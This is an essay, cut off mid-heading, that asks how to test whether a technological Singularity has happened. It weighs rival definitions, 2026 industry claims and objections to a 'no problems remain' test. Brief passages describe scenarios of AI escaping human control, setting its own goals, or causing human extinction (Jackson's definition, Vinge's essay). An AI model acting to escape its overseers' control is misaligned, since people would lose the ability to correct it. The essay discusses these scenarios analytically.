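# How to tell whether a technological Singularity has occurred, if solving every problem is not the test

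## What "the Singularity" means and what a test for it has to do

The technological Singularity is a proposed transition in which technological change, usually driven by greater-than-human intelligence, breaks with all earlier history. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave it its best-known form in 1993. For decades, people argued about whether and when it would happen. In 2026, some of the most prominent people in the AI industry announced that it had begun. Others replied that it plainly had not, and the two sides had no agreed way to settle the question.

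Elon Musk, whose companies include Tesla and SpaceX, said on a podcast in early January that "We have entered the technological singularity", according to LaPresse (2026). Musk compared it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. On 31 January, reacting to a social network on which AI agents post to one another, Musk wrote of "just the very early stages of the singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported. In late July, Musk's wording was "We are in the Singularity". Another round of posts followed in November, for which the best available source is *Welcome to the Singularity*, a forum repost of a Ticker News item by srmanuel (2026). One post welcomed the Singularity because of a claimed safety gain in Tesla's driving software, and another announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived".

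Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more careful, telling Google's developer conference on 19 May, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, reports from a later interview that the line was deliberate and that, for Hassabis, the word "means the era that we're in". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a podcast published on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that remark alongside Musk's and cites an analyst, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who disagreed with both.

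The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more basic complaint in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, writing that none of these people "has actually defined what they mean". That is a little harsh, since Hassabis offered a reading and Musk a simile, but neither gives anybody much to check. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, writing for the University of Sydney, agreed with Marcus that the Singularity has not arrived, but they argued that the term has a precise meaning, which current systems do not fit.

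The press coverage suggests that Marcus is closer to the truth about how the term is used. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the Singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes it as the threshold beyond which humans can no longer predict the technology's advance. These are three different conditions, since a system could speed up AI research while remaining worse than people at most things, and a technology can become unpredictable without being intelligent.

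A shared definition would not end every dispute. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports on two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed about whether it had been met. Theirs was a disagreement about the facts, while much of the rest is about the meaning of "Singularity", a word with a long history.

### The rival definitions

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). The first known use of the word for human history is second-hand. In a 1958 memoir of his late friend John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever-faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs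 as people knew them could not continue. In this version, technical progress in general disrupts the human way of life, without any superhuman machine.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

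Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, combined the two and listed four routes to a greater-than-human mind: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large computer network that does so together with its users, a computer interface so close that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is AI as usually understood. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, but argued that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

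People often cite this essay as the authoritative definition, but Vinge used the word "essence" twice in it, for two different things. The first is superhuman intelligence. The second, some pages later, is the "intellectual runaway", in which such minds produce still better ones. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to lead to the runaway, so he had no reason to separate them. A test has to separate them, because superhuman intelligence could arrive without the runaway following. Riemer and Peter's two conditions, that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and that the system repeatedly improves itself, in effect require both of Vinge's essences.

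Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who made the term popular, returned the emphasis to the pace of change. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* defines the Singularity, in a passage David Wood quotes in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, as a future period when technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expects it because of what he calls accelerating returns, in which each generation of technology helps to build the next, so that technology's powers grow exponentially. He forecasts human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In this version, humans become the superior minds rather than falling behind them.

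Economists who adopted the word use it for an abrupt change in the growth of output, whether or not superhuman minds appear. An economy that used to double every few decades begins to double in years or months, or, in some models, output approaches infinity at a finite date. This definition needs no theory of intelligence and is the easiest one to measure.

Altman's version is the most recent and the least dramatic. "The Gentle Singularity", a blog post from June 2025, says that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence and that so far this is much less weird than it seems it should be. It forecasts systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots working in the physical world in 2027. Fortune (2025) placed Altman among those who expect a slow, or at least slowish, "takeoff", the field's term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. On this view, the transformation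 starts while people remain in control and daily life looks normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that each new capability could then count as another sign that the transformation has arrived, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

Some definitions of the Singularity require that people lose control of AI, and others don't. For Jackson, a Singularity would mean that people had lost control of an AI and that the AI was setting its own goals and sustaining itself. Good's argument doesn't require a loss of control, and Good hoped that the ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. So if a laboratory built a machine that surpassed every human thinker and did exactly as it was told, this would be the decisive event under Good's definition but not under Jackson's.

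### Three schools, three claims

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was already irritated by the confusion over the term in 2007. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools and separated each school's modest core claim from its strong claim.

Accelerating Change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

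The core claim of Vinge's Event Horizon school is that minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind from anything before. The strong claim is that nobody can foresee that future at all, because you would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they will do. Yudkowsky's example is that to know where Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, will move, you must play at its level.

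Yudkowsky named Good and himself as proponents of the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then surge to superintelligence (an intellect that far surpasses the best humans in practically every field) before reaching any physical limit.

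The core claims support one another, but as Yudkowsky observed, the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the Event Horizon claim that nobody can make such forecasts. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion claim that progress would outpace the old curve. Popular accounts still conflate these claims. Journalists sometimes describe Kurzweil's Singularity as the point where progress becomes impossible to predict, although Kurzweil has given it a date and a multiplier.

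Any one of the three could happen without the others. Technology might go on accelerating for a century with human researchers in charge. Or a superhuman mind might transform life beyond recognition but find that improving itself gets harder as fast as it gets cleverer. That would be a horizon without an explosion. An explosion might also leave some things predictable, just as a spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still guess who will win. A single yes or no to "has the Singularity occurred?" would therefore hide which of the three had happened, so anyone proposing a test should say which claim it tests.

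The Extropians, an early transhumanist movement, had an older definition of the Singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky also mentioned this definition, but dismissed it on the grounds that nothing follows from it. The definition is impractical too, because nobody can recognise the peak until the slowing has started.

### What a test has to do

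Suppose someone wakes up, sees wet pavement from the window, and wonders whether it rained in the night. Water falling from the sky is a criterion for rain, a condition that is part of the event's definition. The wet pavement is a marker, an observable sign that makes the event more or less likely to have occurred but is not part of its definition.

Whether an observation is a criterion for the Singularity or only a marker of it depends on the definition. For an economist, a sharp and lasting jump in economic growth would be the criterion, so it would settle the question. For Vinge it would be at most a marker, since the glut of riches he described could produce a boom without a superhuman mind. Similarly, Marcus points out that the promised age of abundance has not come, but how much this matters depends on whether abundance is part of the Singularity or only something enthusiasts expect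 to follow it.

A test must also specify whether it detects the Singularity's onset or its completion. The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026) reports that Musk told an audience at Davos in January that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of 2026 and would arrive no later than 2027. Only weeks earlier, he had declared that we had entered the Singularity. The two statements contradict each other if superhuman intelligence is the criterion, but not if "entered" refers to the start of a process that will end in superhuman intelligence. The black-hole comparison blurs this distinction, because a traveller crosses a black hole's event horizon before reaching its singularity. Hassabis's foothills metaphor describes a still earlier stage. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced, he said that people would realise in ten years where they had been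 standing.

A test for whether a transition is complete will miss one that has begun but not finished. In 1850 most of the world's people still worked the land, yet the Industrial Revolution had begun decades earlier. The opposite mistake is to conclude from the first few factories that the whole world has industrialised.

Any test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a yes when the event has not happened. If wet pavement is the test for rain, a passing street cleaner can produce one. A false negative is a no when the event has happened, as when rain falls at midnight and the pavement dries by dawn. Making a test stricter usually reduces false positives but adds false negatives. Wood's definition requires a radical discontinuity, a trigger in AI comprehensively more intelligent than humans, a duration of at most perhaps a decade, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee.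 Few false positives would meet all four conditions, but a Singularity that took fifteen years would fail the third. According to Wood, the training company Singularity University uses the word loosely, for the sort of disruption that digital photography brought to film, which would make Singularities common. Hassabis's "era that we're in" would be an even looser test, since people are always in some era.

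Which error is worse depends on how someone plans to use the answer. An employer who believes too early that machines have overtaken people may dismiss staff and then have to rehire them, which Marcus reports is happening. Wood worries more about the opposite error, because he thinks it will probably be too late to react once superintelligent AI has emerged.

Few markers are free of both errors, so it helps to have a measure of how much a given marker is worth. The usual one is the likelihood ratio:

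likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the event occurred) / P(observation, if it did not)

Suppose the pavement is wet after nine rainy nights in ten, and also after one dry night in ten because of the street cleaner. The ratio for a wet pavement is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Multiplying the earlier odds of rain by this ratio gives the new odds. If the forecast gave one chance in five of rain, the odds were 1 to 4. A wet pavement raises them to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69 percent. A dry pavement has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and lowers the probability to about 3 percent. Finding the street still there in the morning has a ratio of 1 because it was equally certain with or without rain, so it is no evidence either way.

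The conclusion depends on the starting probability as well as the ratio. Someone in a desert town who started at one chance in a hundred would see the same wet pavement, accept the same ratio of 9, and end at about 8 percent. This is one way two experts can accept the same test and reach different verdicts.

We can also use the ratio to weigh the announcements of 2026, by asking how much likelier each speaker was to make the announcement in a world with a Singularity than in a world with fast but ordinary progress. Electrek (2026), which is critical of Musk, recalls that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of mental work) by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when 2025 ended without it. Someone with that record, and with AI products to sell, might well declare a Singularity in either world, so the ratio for his declaration is not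 far above 1. This neither confirms nor refutes the declaration, so a test needs other evidence.

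## The test that every problem has been solved

Since announcements are weak evidence, we might look at the state of the world instead. It can seem obvious that no Singularity has occurred, because people still get cancer, pay rent and fight wars. That reasoning relies on the solved-problems test, the rule that a Singularity has occurred only if no problems, or no serious ones, remain.

The main objection to the test is that no world could pass it. If so, the world would fail whether or not a Singularity had occurred. The likelihood ratio for a failure would be exactly 1, and remaining problems such as cancer or high rent would not be evidence either way. But "no problems remain" can mean several things, and the objection is much stronger against some of these meanings than others.

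### Four versions of the test

In 2013 Thad Starner, the technical manager of Google Glass, said that people were already living the singularity. The pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2013) replied in *Is The Singularity Happening Now?* with a checklist and required every item on it. Crime and government must be gone, work must be unnecessary, and everything must be free. Anyone who wants immortality must be able to have it, intelligence and travel must have no limits, and people must be able to create new universes easily. The blogger concluded that if you are mortal and cannot print a universe, the intelligence explosion has not happened.

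The list rests on the idea that every other resource flows from intelligence, so an explosion of intelligence would end every shortage. On this view, crime and government exist only because of shortages, so they would end too. A few months later, in *Singularity Defined and Refined*, Singularity Utopia (2013) called post-scarcity a clearer way to define the Singularity. That makes the end of scarcity a criterion and not just a hoped-for result. This is the no-scarcity version of the test.

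The no-problems version is even stronger, and few people defend it. Singularity Utopia came close in an earlier essay, *Utopia is Inevitable!* (2012), which promised a way of life "utterly flawless for all people". Critics describe this version more often than supporters do, to make fun of it.

The technical version requires only that all technical problems be solved. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on the blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against this idea, which he attributed to Vinge and Kurzweil. As he described it, a smarter-than-human AI builds smarter ones, and this continues "until all technical problems are quickly solved". Vinge, at least, expected this to result from the Singularity but did not include it in the definition.

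The last version, the dated list, requires that none of today's problems remain. Hardly anyone offers it as a definition, but people use it whenever they argue that the Singularity cannot have happened because people still die. Singularity Utopia's June 2013 essay opens with that argument. io9's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen* conflates the dated list with the no-problems version when it mocks believers for expecting a world where today's problems are gone and no new ones have appeared.

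The test has two versions, a no-problems version and a dated-list version. Let P(t) be the set of problems that exist at time t. The no-problems version requires P(t) to be empty at some later date. The dated-list version requires only that every problem in P(2026) is gone. New problems keep adding to P(t), but not to P(2026), which is fixed.

None of the four versions of the test has been met as of late 2026. How much this result matters depends on the objection, which has four premises.

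### Solutions that create new problems

The first premise is that solving a problem creates new ones. The philosopher Karl Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, put this into a schema for the growth of knowledge, which he admitted was somewhat oversimplified:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

People start from a problem (P1), propose a tentative theory (TT), and eliminate errors (EE) through criticism or experiment, which leads to new problems (P2). Nobody intends the new problems, which "emerge autonomously", in Popper's phrase, from relationships that the new theory created. His standard example is counting. When people invented the natural numbers, they also created the primes and the difference between odd and even numbers, without intending to. The primes then led to questions such as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

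The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, turned the idea into a principle in *The Beginning of Infinity*: "It is inevitable that we face problems, but no particular problem is inevitable" (from extracts collected by Nat Eliason). He reasons that human knowledge will always be infinitely far from complete. He adds that a state without problems would be a state without creative thought, and that its "other name is death" (quoted in the blog post *on importance of problems*, 2023).

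Taken literally, that last remark slightly weakens the objection. If a problem is something that troubles somebody, a lifeless planet has no problems, so it passes the no-problems version of the test. The objection should therefore be that no world could pass while people in it still think and want things.

Kelly applies the same idea to technology. Ships brought shipwrecks, and cheap food made people obese. He thinks more powerful inventions cause bigger problems, so he expects AI to cause the biggest yet. Instead of utopia, he hopes for "protopia", his word for a future that gets one or two percent better each year but is never free of problems. The essay on io9 makes the same case with examples from history. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria then evolved resistance to it. Reformers expected industry to abolish drudgery, but in the 1840s Friedrich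 Engels walked through Manchester and found lives ruined by pollution and factory towns.

I think the premise is true in Popper's sense of "problem", which is narrower than it looks. For Popper, a problem is a gap or contradiction in knowledge, and it exists whether or not it bothers anybody. He held that a book of logarithms printed by a computer contains knowledge even if nobody ever reads it. In the same way, Goldbach's conjecture would be a problem in a city of contented people who had never heard of it. Deutsch also speaks of problems "in the benign sense of the word". If open questions count as problems, Popper's schema defeats the no-problems version, but it doesn't imply that anyone will be poor or ill.

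Kelly's examples are harms, so they are relevant to the other versions too. But Kelly is generalising from history, and harms could still end even if solutions sometimes cause new ones. Suppose people have 100 problems and each solution creates, on average, half a new one. They will solve 100, then 50, then 25, and so on, and run out after about 200. The problems never end only if each solution creates at least one new problem. Kelly's first statement of the idea, *Protopia* (The Technium, 2011), does claim "as many new problems as new benefits", and Morris (2012), in *Utopia?! Get real!*, says much the same of the Singularity, but neither tried to count them.

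New problems can also be smaller than the ones they replace. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that for most of human history a ten-kilometre asteroid on course for Earth would have ended the species, whereas now it would mean higher taxes. That may be too optimistic about asteroid defence, but a threat of extinction can clearly become a public expense.

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) gives another reason to doubt that harms must go on forever. He imagines that people develop superintelligence safely, use it well, and reach technological maturity, the stage at which they have nearly every capability that physics allows. He calls the result a "solved world". Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes this world as post-work and post-scarcity. Bostrom also calls it "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody's effort is needed for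 any practical purpose.

If technology can be finished, so can the supply of side effects from new inventions. Kelly's evidence all comes from centuries when people kept inventing things, so it cannot show what would happen after they stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes a passage in which Bostrom suggests that life in a civilisation that can develop no further might still be varied, like a kaleidoscope whose patterns keep changing within fixed rules. Deutsch would deny that any civilisation could reach this point. He and Bostrom disagree about whether useful knowledge is finite, and nobody knows whether it is.

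### Greater minds and larger problems

The second premise is about the minds that would do the solving. Yudkowsky (2002) argued in *Singularity Fun Theory* that a superintelligence would run out of problems later than people do, not sooner as one might expect, and used the Rubik's Cube as his example.

Yudkowsky claims that each increase in intelligence opens up more new problems than it makes routine. Working out how to solve a Rubik's Cube for the first time is hard and enjoyable, but solving another scrambled Cube by the same method is routine. A smarter mind generalises better, so more problems look routine to it. A superhuman mind may see the four-dimensional Cube as the same problem again, while a person sees it as wholly new. But the superhuman mind can also understand problems that the person cannot state. Humans, similarly, grow bored with puzzles that would occupy an ape for years,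 and have moved on to mathematics and engineering.

Part of the argument is arithmetic. If you can write a problem as a string of n binary digits, there are 2^n possible strings, and each extra digit doubles the number. But most of those strings are gibberish or trivial variations. The argument depends on how many interesting problems a mind can understand, and Yudkowsky admitted he had no mathematics to show that this number grows exponentially with intelligence. His evidence was the single step from apes to humans. He has since marked the essay as obsolete and referred readers to a later series.

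Even if the premise is right, it hardly helps the objection. Yudkowsky was trying to reassure people who feared that eternal life would be boring, and for him the endless supply of problems was good news. A chess player who discovers the game of Go has a larger space of problems than before, and she is not worse off. So greater minds may well have more open questions, as Popper would expect, but that is no reason to think that they will have more hardship. (Whether the novelty of such problems could itself be evidence of a Singularity is a separate matter.)

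### Problems that no intelligence can solve

The first two premises are about new problems arising. The third is that some problems will remain unsolved however intelligent anyone becomes. The best examples come from mathematics, where there are proofs of this.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had such a program, H. They could then write another program, D, which runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H outputs that D will stop and stops if H outputs that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent H is, so it also applies to a superintelligence running on a computer.

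This limit also applies to ordinary mathematics. A program that checks the even numbers from 4 up, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Someone may settle that conjecture, but no machine can correctly answer every question about whether a program stops.

But people are bad at guessing which questions can't be answered. One of Popper's example sentences in 1968 was that Fermat's last theorem might be undecidable, and Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. Deutsch told Patel that anyone who calls a problem insoluble should explain why. Turing gave such an explanation, but Deutsch thinks people who say consciousness can never be explained have not.

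Deutsch also doubts that undecidability matters much for understanding the world. If a law of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could write the function down and study its properties, although they could not always calculate its values. Mathematicians also treat a problem as finished once it is proved impossible, as with squaring the circle with ruler and compass. If "solved" means "solved or shown to be impossible", Turing's theorem is a much smaller obstacle to the technical version, though some questions would still get neither answer.

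Physical limits are harder to dismiss, because explaining them does not remove the inconvenience. Nothing travels faster than light, so someone on Mars will always wait at least three minutes for a message from Earth. Deutsch points out that some route-planning puzzles are so large that nobody could solve them within the age of the universe. Such limits rule out the limitlessness that Singularity Utopia demands, but a world without hunger or disease would still be possible.

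The strongest counterexamples to the no-scarcity version are social. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch drew attention to positional goods, whose value depends on how much you have relative to other people, or on other people not having them. If a hundred people want to come first in the same race, at most one can, barring a tie, even if everyone runs twice as fast. Likewise, not everyone can have high status or a house on an uncrowded beach.

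Bostrom concedes that positional goods are one of the exceptions even in a world where people can reshape almost anything at will, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). *New Book Summary*, an outline of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, lists status and physical limits among the sources of scarcity that would remain.

Smith reports that Bostrom draws on Hirsch to argue that nations would have to control population together because land is finite. Bostrom has written that even rapid space colonisation could not keep pace with "a free-breeding population of uploads" (minds that run on computers and can copy themselves). Settlers cannot travel faster than light, so the space they can reach is at most a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000 of expansion, that volume grows a thousandfold,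 while a population that doubles every century grows by a factor of about 10^27. Shortage therefore returns unless someone limits births, which makes a checklist that requires both limitless resources and the end of all government hard to satisfy.

### People who want different worlds

The fourth premise is that people may disagree about what to do with resources even when they are plentiful. Morris put this as the proverb that one person's utopia is another's nightmare, and Kelly says that one person's utopia will become another's prison. Kelly adds that people are fickle, so a world that perfectly fits their wishes today may not suit them later.

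Singularity Utopia replied to Morris in *Utopia is Inevitable!* with two answers. The first is that scarcity causes every disagreement, so disagreements will end when scarcity does. The second is that if any remain, each person can have a separate universe.

The first answer is not believable. Two people with everything they need can still disagree about whether it is wrong to create a mind that will suffer. *Astral Codex Ten* describes a more modest dispute that could arise in Bostrom's solved world. Bostrom mentions "utopia-free zones", where the machines that grant every wish do not operate, so climbing a mountain there carries a real risk of death. A climber might fall into a crevasse and beg for rescue. People could disagree about whether the law should let anyone enter a zone where no rescue will come, even if they later beg for it. More intelligence might help them think about this,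 but the dispute is not caused by a shortage of anything.

The second answer works for differences in taste. If there are enough places to live, someone who likes crowds and someone who likes silence can live apart and both be satisfied. It fails for wishes about how other people live. If I believe that nobody should create suffering minds, I will still be unhappy if my neighbour does it in another universe. Separation also doesn't help when two people love the same person, who can love only one of them back.

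In Bostrom's world, people could also change human nature, a remedy that Singularity Utopia did not discuss. They could edit out jealousy, ambition or an inconvenient moral conviction, which might end a conflict. But someone who thinks a conviction is true will not see its removal as a solution, and people would have to agree on whose convictions to remove. Sedating everybody would also end every complaint. Anyone who wants the test to distinguish utopia from sedation has to rule out at least some of these edits, and the conflicts those edits would have ended then return.

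So the fourth premise still holds. I think it is the strongest of the four against the no-problems version, because it doesn't depend on a theory of knowledge and is true even if technology is complete.

### Chosen, trivial and philosophical problems

People might want to keep some of the problems that remain in a solved world. Bernard Suits's philosophical dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) describes a utopia where machines supply every good on request, scientists have answered every question, and nobody has psychological troubles. The only thing left to do is play games, and Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

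The definition covers more than chess. One of Suits's characters, John Striver, builds houses by hand although he could have one instantly. Another, William Seeker, works on scientific questions and refuses to look up the answers. Both are playing games, because they choose a slow method for the sake of doing it. Bostrom relies on the same idea when he includes sport among the pursuits of a solved world. *Astral Codex Ten* points out that a climber can already take a helicopter to the top of a mountain, but everyone knows that this is cheating. People have also kept playing chess for decades after machines began to beat the world champion, which gives the idea some support from real life.

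One way to decide whether chosen problems should count against the test is to ask whether the person would accept an effortless remedy. A patient with cancer would take the cure, but the climber would refuse the helicopter. On this rule, Striver and Seeker have no problem that counts. The rule also excludes some positional goods, because a runner who wants to win does not want the organisers to hand over the medal, and the losers chose to enter. It does not exclude all of them, because the unlucky lover never chose to enter a contest.

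A chosen problem can also stop being chosen, as it does for the climber in the crevasse. Knowing that all of one's obstacles are optional might also become a burden. Near the end of Suits's book, the Grasshopper imagines that the Strivers and Seekers decide a life of mere games is not worth living, and start persuading themselves that handmade houses are better and that the old scientific questions need answering again. Bostrom's book is largely about this difficulty, which, according to the Kirkus review of *Deep Utopia*, he calls "the problem we will face after we have solved all the other problems". Anyone who suffers from it would take a remedy, so it counts as a problem. Bostrom thinks remedies exist, from art and ritual to engineered feelings of meaning, but *Astral Codex Ten* doubts that some of them would work. The reviewer asks whether weightlifting would still be a sport if science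 could predict exactly how much every weightlifter will lift.

Trivial problems also pass the remedy test, since anyone with a stubbed toe wants it to stop hurting. But the test that every problem has been solved is useless if a stubbed toe is enough to fail it, so supporters have to say "no serious problems" instead. Someone then has to decide which problems are serious, and people tend to change their answer as conditions improve. For example, people consider an hour-long power cut serious only where the power is normally on.

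The test should leave out purely philosophical problems, such as why there is something rather than nothing. Some people want answers to them, but we are testing for a change in technology, which could happen while metaphysicians still disagreed. Questions about how to live are harder to leave out, because people act on their answers, and we have already discussed such questions as conflicts of ideals.

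### The versions that survive

These exclusions answer Popper's and Yudkowsky's objections to the no-problems version, as well as the example of the stubbed toe, but they don't cover rival lovers or people who object to how others live. A world could pass only by removing the people or changing what they want. Any world we would recognise as inhabited by people would therefore fail, so the objection succeeds, and failing this version is no evidence about whether a Singularity has occurred.

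The no-scarcity version fails as Singularity Utopia wrote it, because "anything they want" includes first place in a contest and a beach to oneself, which not everyone can have. A more modest version would require only that everyone has ample food, shelter, energy and medical care without having to work. The four premises don't rule that out, provided that people limit their population. But this version covers only a short list of goods, much like the dated list, rather than scarcity in general.

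The technical version of the test is coherent, and Bostrom's solved world is an attempt to describe a world that passes it. Whether such a world could exist depends on whether useful knowledge has an end, and Bostrom and Deutsch disagree about that. But even if a world did pass, its inhabitants would have trouble knowing it, because running out of ideas would look to them much like running out of technical problems. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson declared that the more important fundamental laws of physical science had probably all been discovered. Relativity and quantum theory followed within about thirty years.

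The test would also detect a Singularity late. Kelly argues against "thinkism", his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, on the grounds that experiments take time. No mind can work out how cells age from the existing literature alone, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Somebody has to run experiments, which can go no faster than the cells grow. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but people must check them against the things they simulate. Kelly therefore expects "not much" to happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears.

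Kelly may underestimate how much a better mind could do with existing data. He doubted, for example, that an AI could solve protein folding in a few hours. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. But consistent with Kelly's argument, AlphaFold had learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that experimenters had spent decades determining. His argument shows that a superintelligence could exist for years while a great many technical problems stayed open, though it doesn't show that any of them is insoluble.

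That leaves the dated list, and the first two premises don't apply to it. If a cure for cancer causes a new disease, that disease was not on the list. Smallpox would have been near the top of any such list in 1800. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and the problems that have arisen since do not put it back on the list. The objection draws heavily on Deutsch's claim that problems are inevitable, but he also holds that no particular problem is inevitable, and that people can achieve anything the laws of nature permit once they have the right knowledge. If he is right, every item on a finite list can be crossed off, provided that solving it is physically possible.

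The list should leave out impossible items, such as a program that decides whether any other program will stop, or a way for everyone to be first. It should also leave out disputes between ideals, unless one side is likely to change its mind. The remaining items should describe results, not causes. The item "infections that penicillin can cure" could pass while people still die of resistant bacteria, which would look like a new problem. The item "people dying of bacterial infections" would include those deaths. Items may also disappear without anybody solving them. A list from 1850 might have included the high price of whale oil, which stopped mattering once people lit their homes with something else. This should count, because the dated list requires only that the problem has gone.

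The dated list, then, is a test that a world could pass. Passing it is not the same as having a Singularity, and either could come without the other. (A list of tasks for machines to perform is a different thing again, since it tests what AI can do and not what has become of the world.)

An unsolved problem is stronger evidence against a Singularity the longer the Singularity is supposed to have been under way. Suppose that the list includes cancer and ageing, and that a Singularity began last year. Because experiments take time, there might be a 99 percent chance that some items are still unsolved. Without a Singularity the chance is practically 100 percent, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.99, and cancer remaining unsolved in 2026 is almost no evidence against a Singularity. Now suppose that we use the same list fifty years after the supposed beginning, and that by then only 30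 percent of worlds with a Singularity would still have unsolved items, compared with 90 percent of worlds without one. The ratio falls to one third. These percentages are invented, but the ratio would fall over time on any plausible figures.

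## A Singularity without utopia, and utopia without a Singularity

The second objection to the solved-problems test is that even a version a world could pass, such as the dated list, measures how well things went rather than whether a Singularity occurred. Passing the list would show that people's lives had improved a great deal, but not that a Singularity had improved them. Similarly, a patient's health doesn't show whether she has had an operation, because some patients die in surgery and many healthy people have never needed it.

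A Singularity and a utopia can each occur without the other, so there are four possible combinations. In the table below, "Singularity" means the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, the first of Vinge's two essences. "Utopia" means that the serious problems on today's list are gone and that people are still around to benefit. Without the second condition, a planet with no people left would count as a utopia.

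| | Utopia | No utopia |
|---|---|---|
| **Singularity** | Superhuman minds arise, and people share in the benefits | Superhuman minds arise, and people die out or a small elite keeps the gains |
| **No Singularity** | Technology stops advancing once everyone is comfortable | Life goes on much as it does now, or civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers |

### Superhuman minds and bad outcomes

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad" and named human extinction as one possibility. He also cited the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens.

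Vinge thought that extinction might not be the scariest outcome. Just as people use animals, superhuman minds might use minds of roughly human ability, perhaps as components in machines. Some of these minds might be quite humanlike, but so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. They might be the closest thing to humans left. In all these cases the Singularity would have happened, but the solved-problems test would give a false negative.

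The outcome could also be bad for most people and very good for a few. Vinge saw this danger in the direct amplification of human intelligence, which he said would create "a rather sinister elite", because people have evolved to treat competition as deadly. The investor Vinod Khosla worries about ownership. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his warning that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability. Khosla argues that earlier inventions, such as the microprocessor, helped people do more with their brains, whereas AI replaces brainpower. This could make abundance possible without determining who receives it.

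Suppose the richest 1 percent of a country receive 20 of every 100 units of income. Superhuman machines then raise the total tenfold, to 1,000, and all the growth goes to the 1 percent, who own the machines. They now receive 920 units, while everyone else still shares 80. Average income is ten times what it was, but if prices haven't changed, 99 people in 100 find it just as hard to pay the rent. A dated list that included poverty would fail, even though the machines were as capable as Good had imagined.

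Vinge did describe a happy case, in which people would become their own successors, live as long as they could make the universe last, and be kind to those who chose to stay unaltered. The unaltered might seem to be the masters of "godlike slaves". But he thought that after a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop, and a mind that did grow might have little fellow-feeling left for the person it had once been. So the best outcome he could think of would pass the dated list but fail the no-problems version.

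### Comfort without superhuman minds

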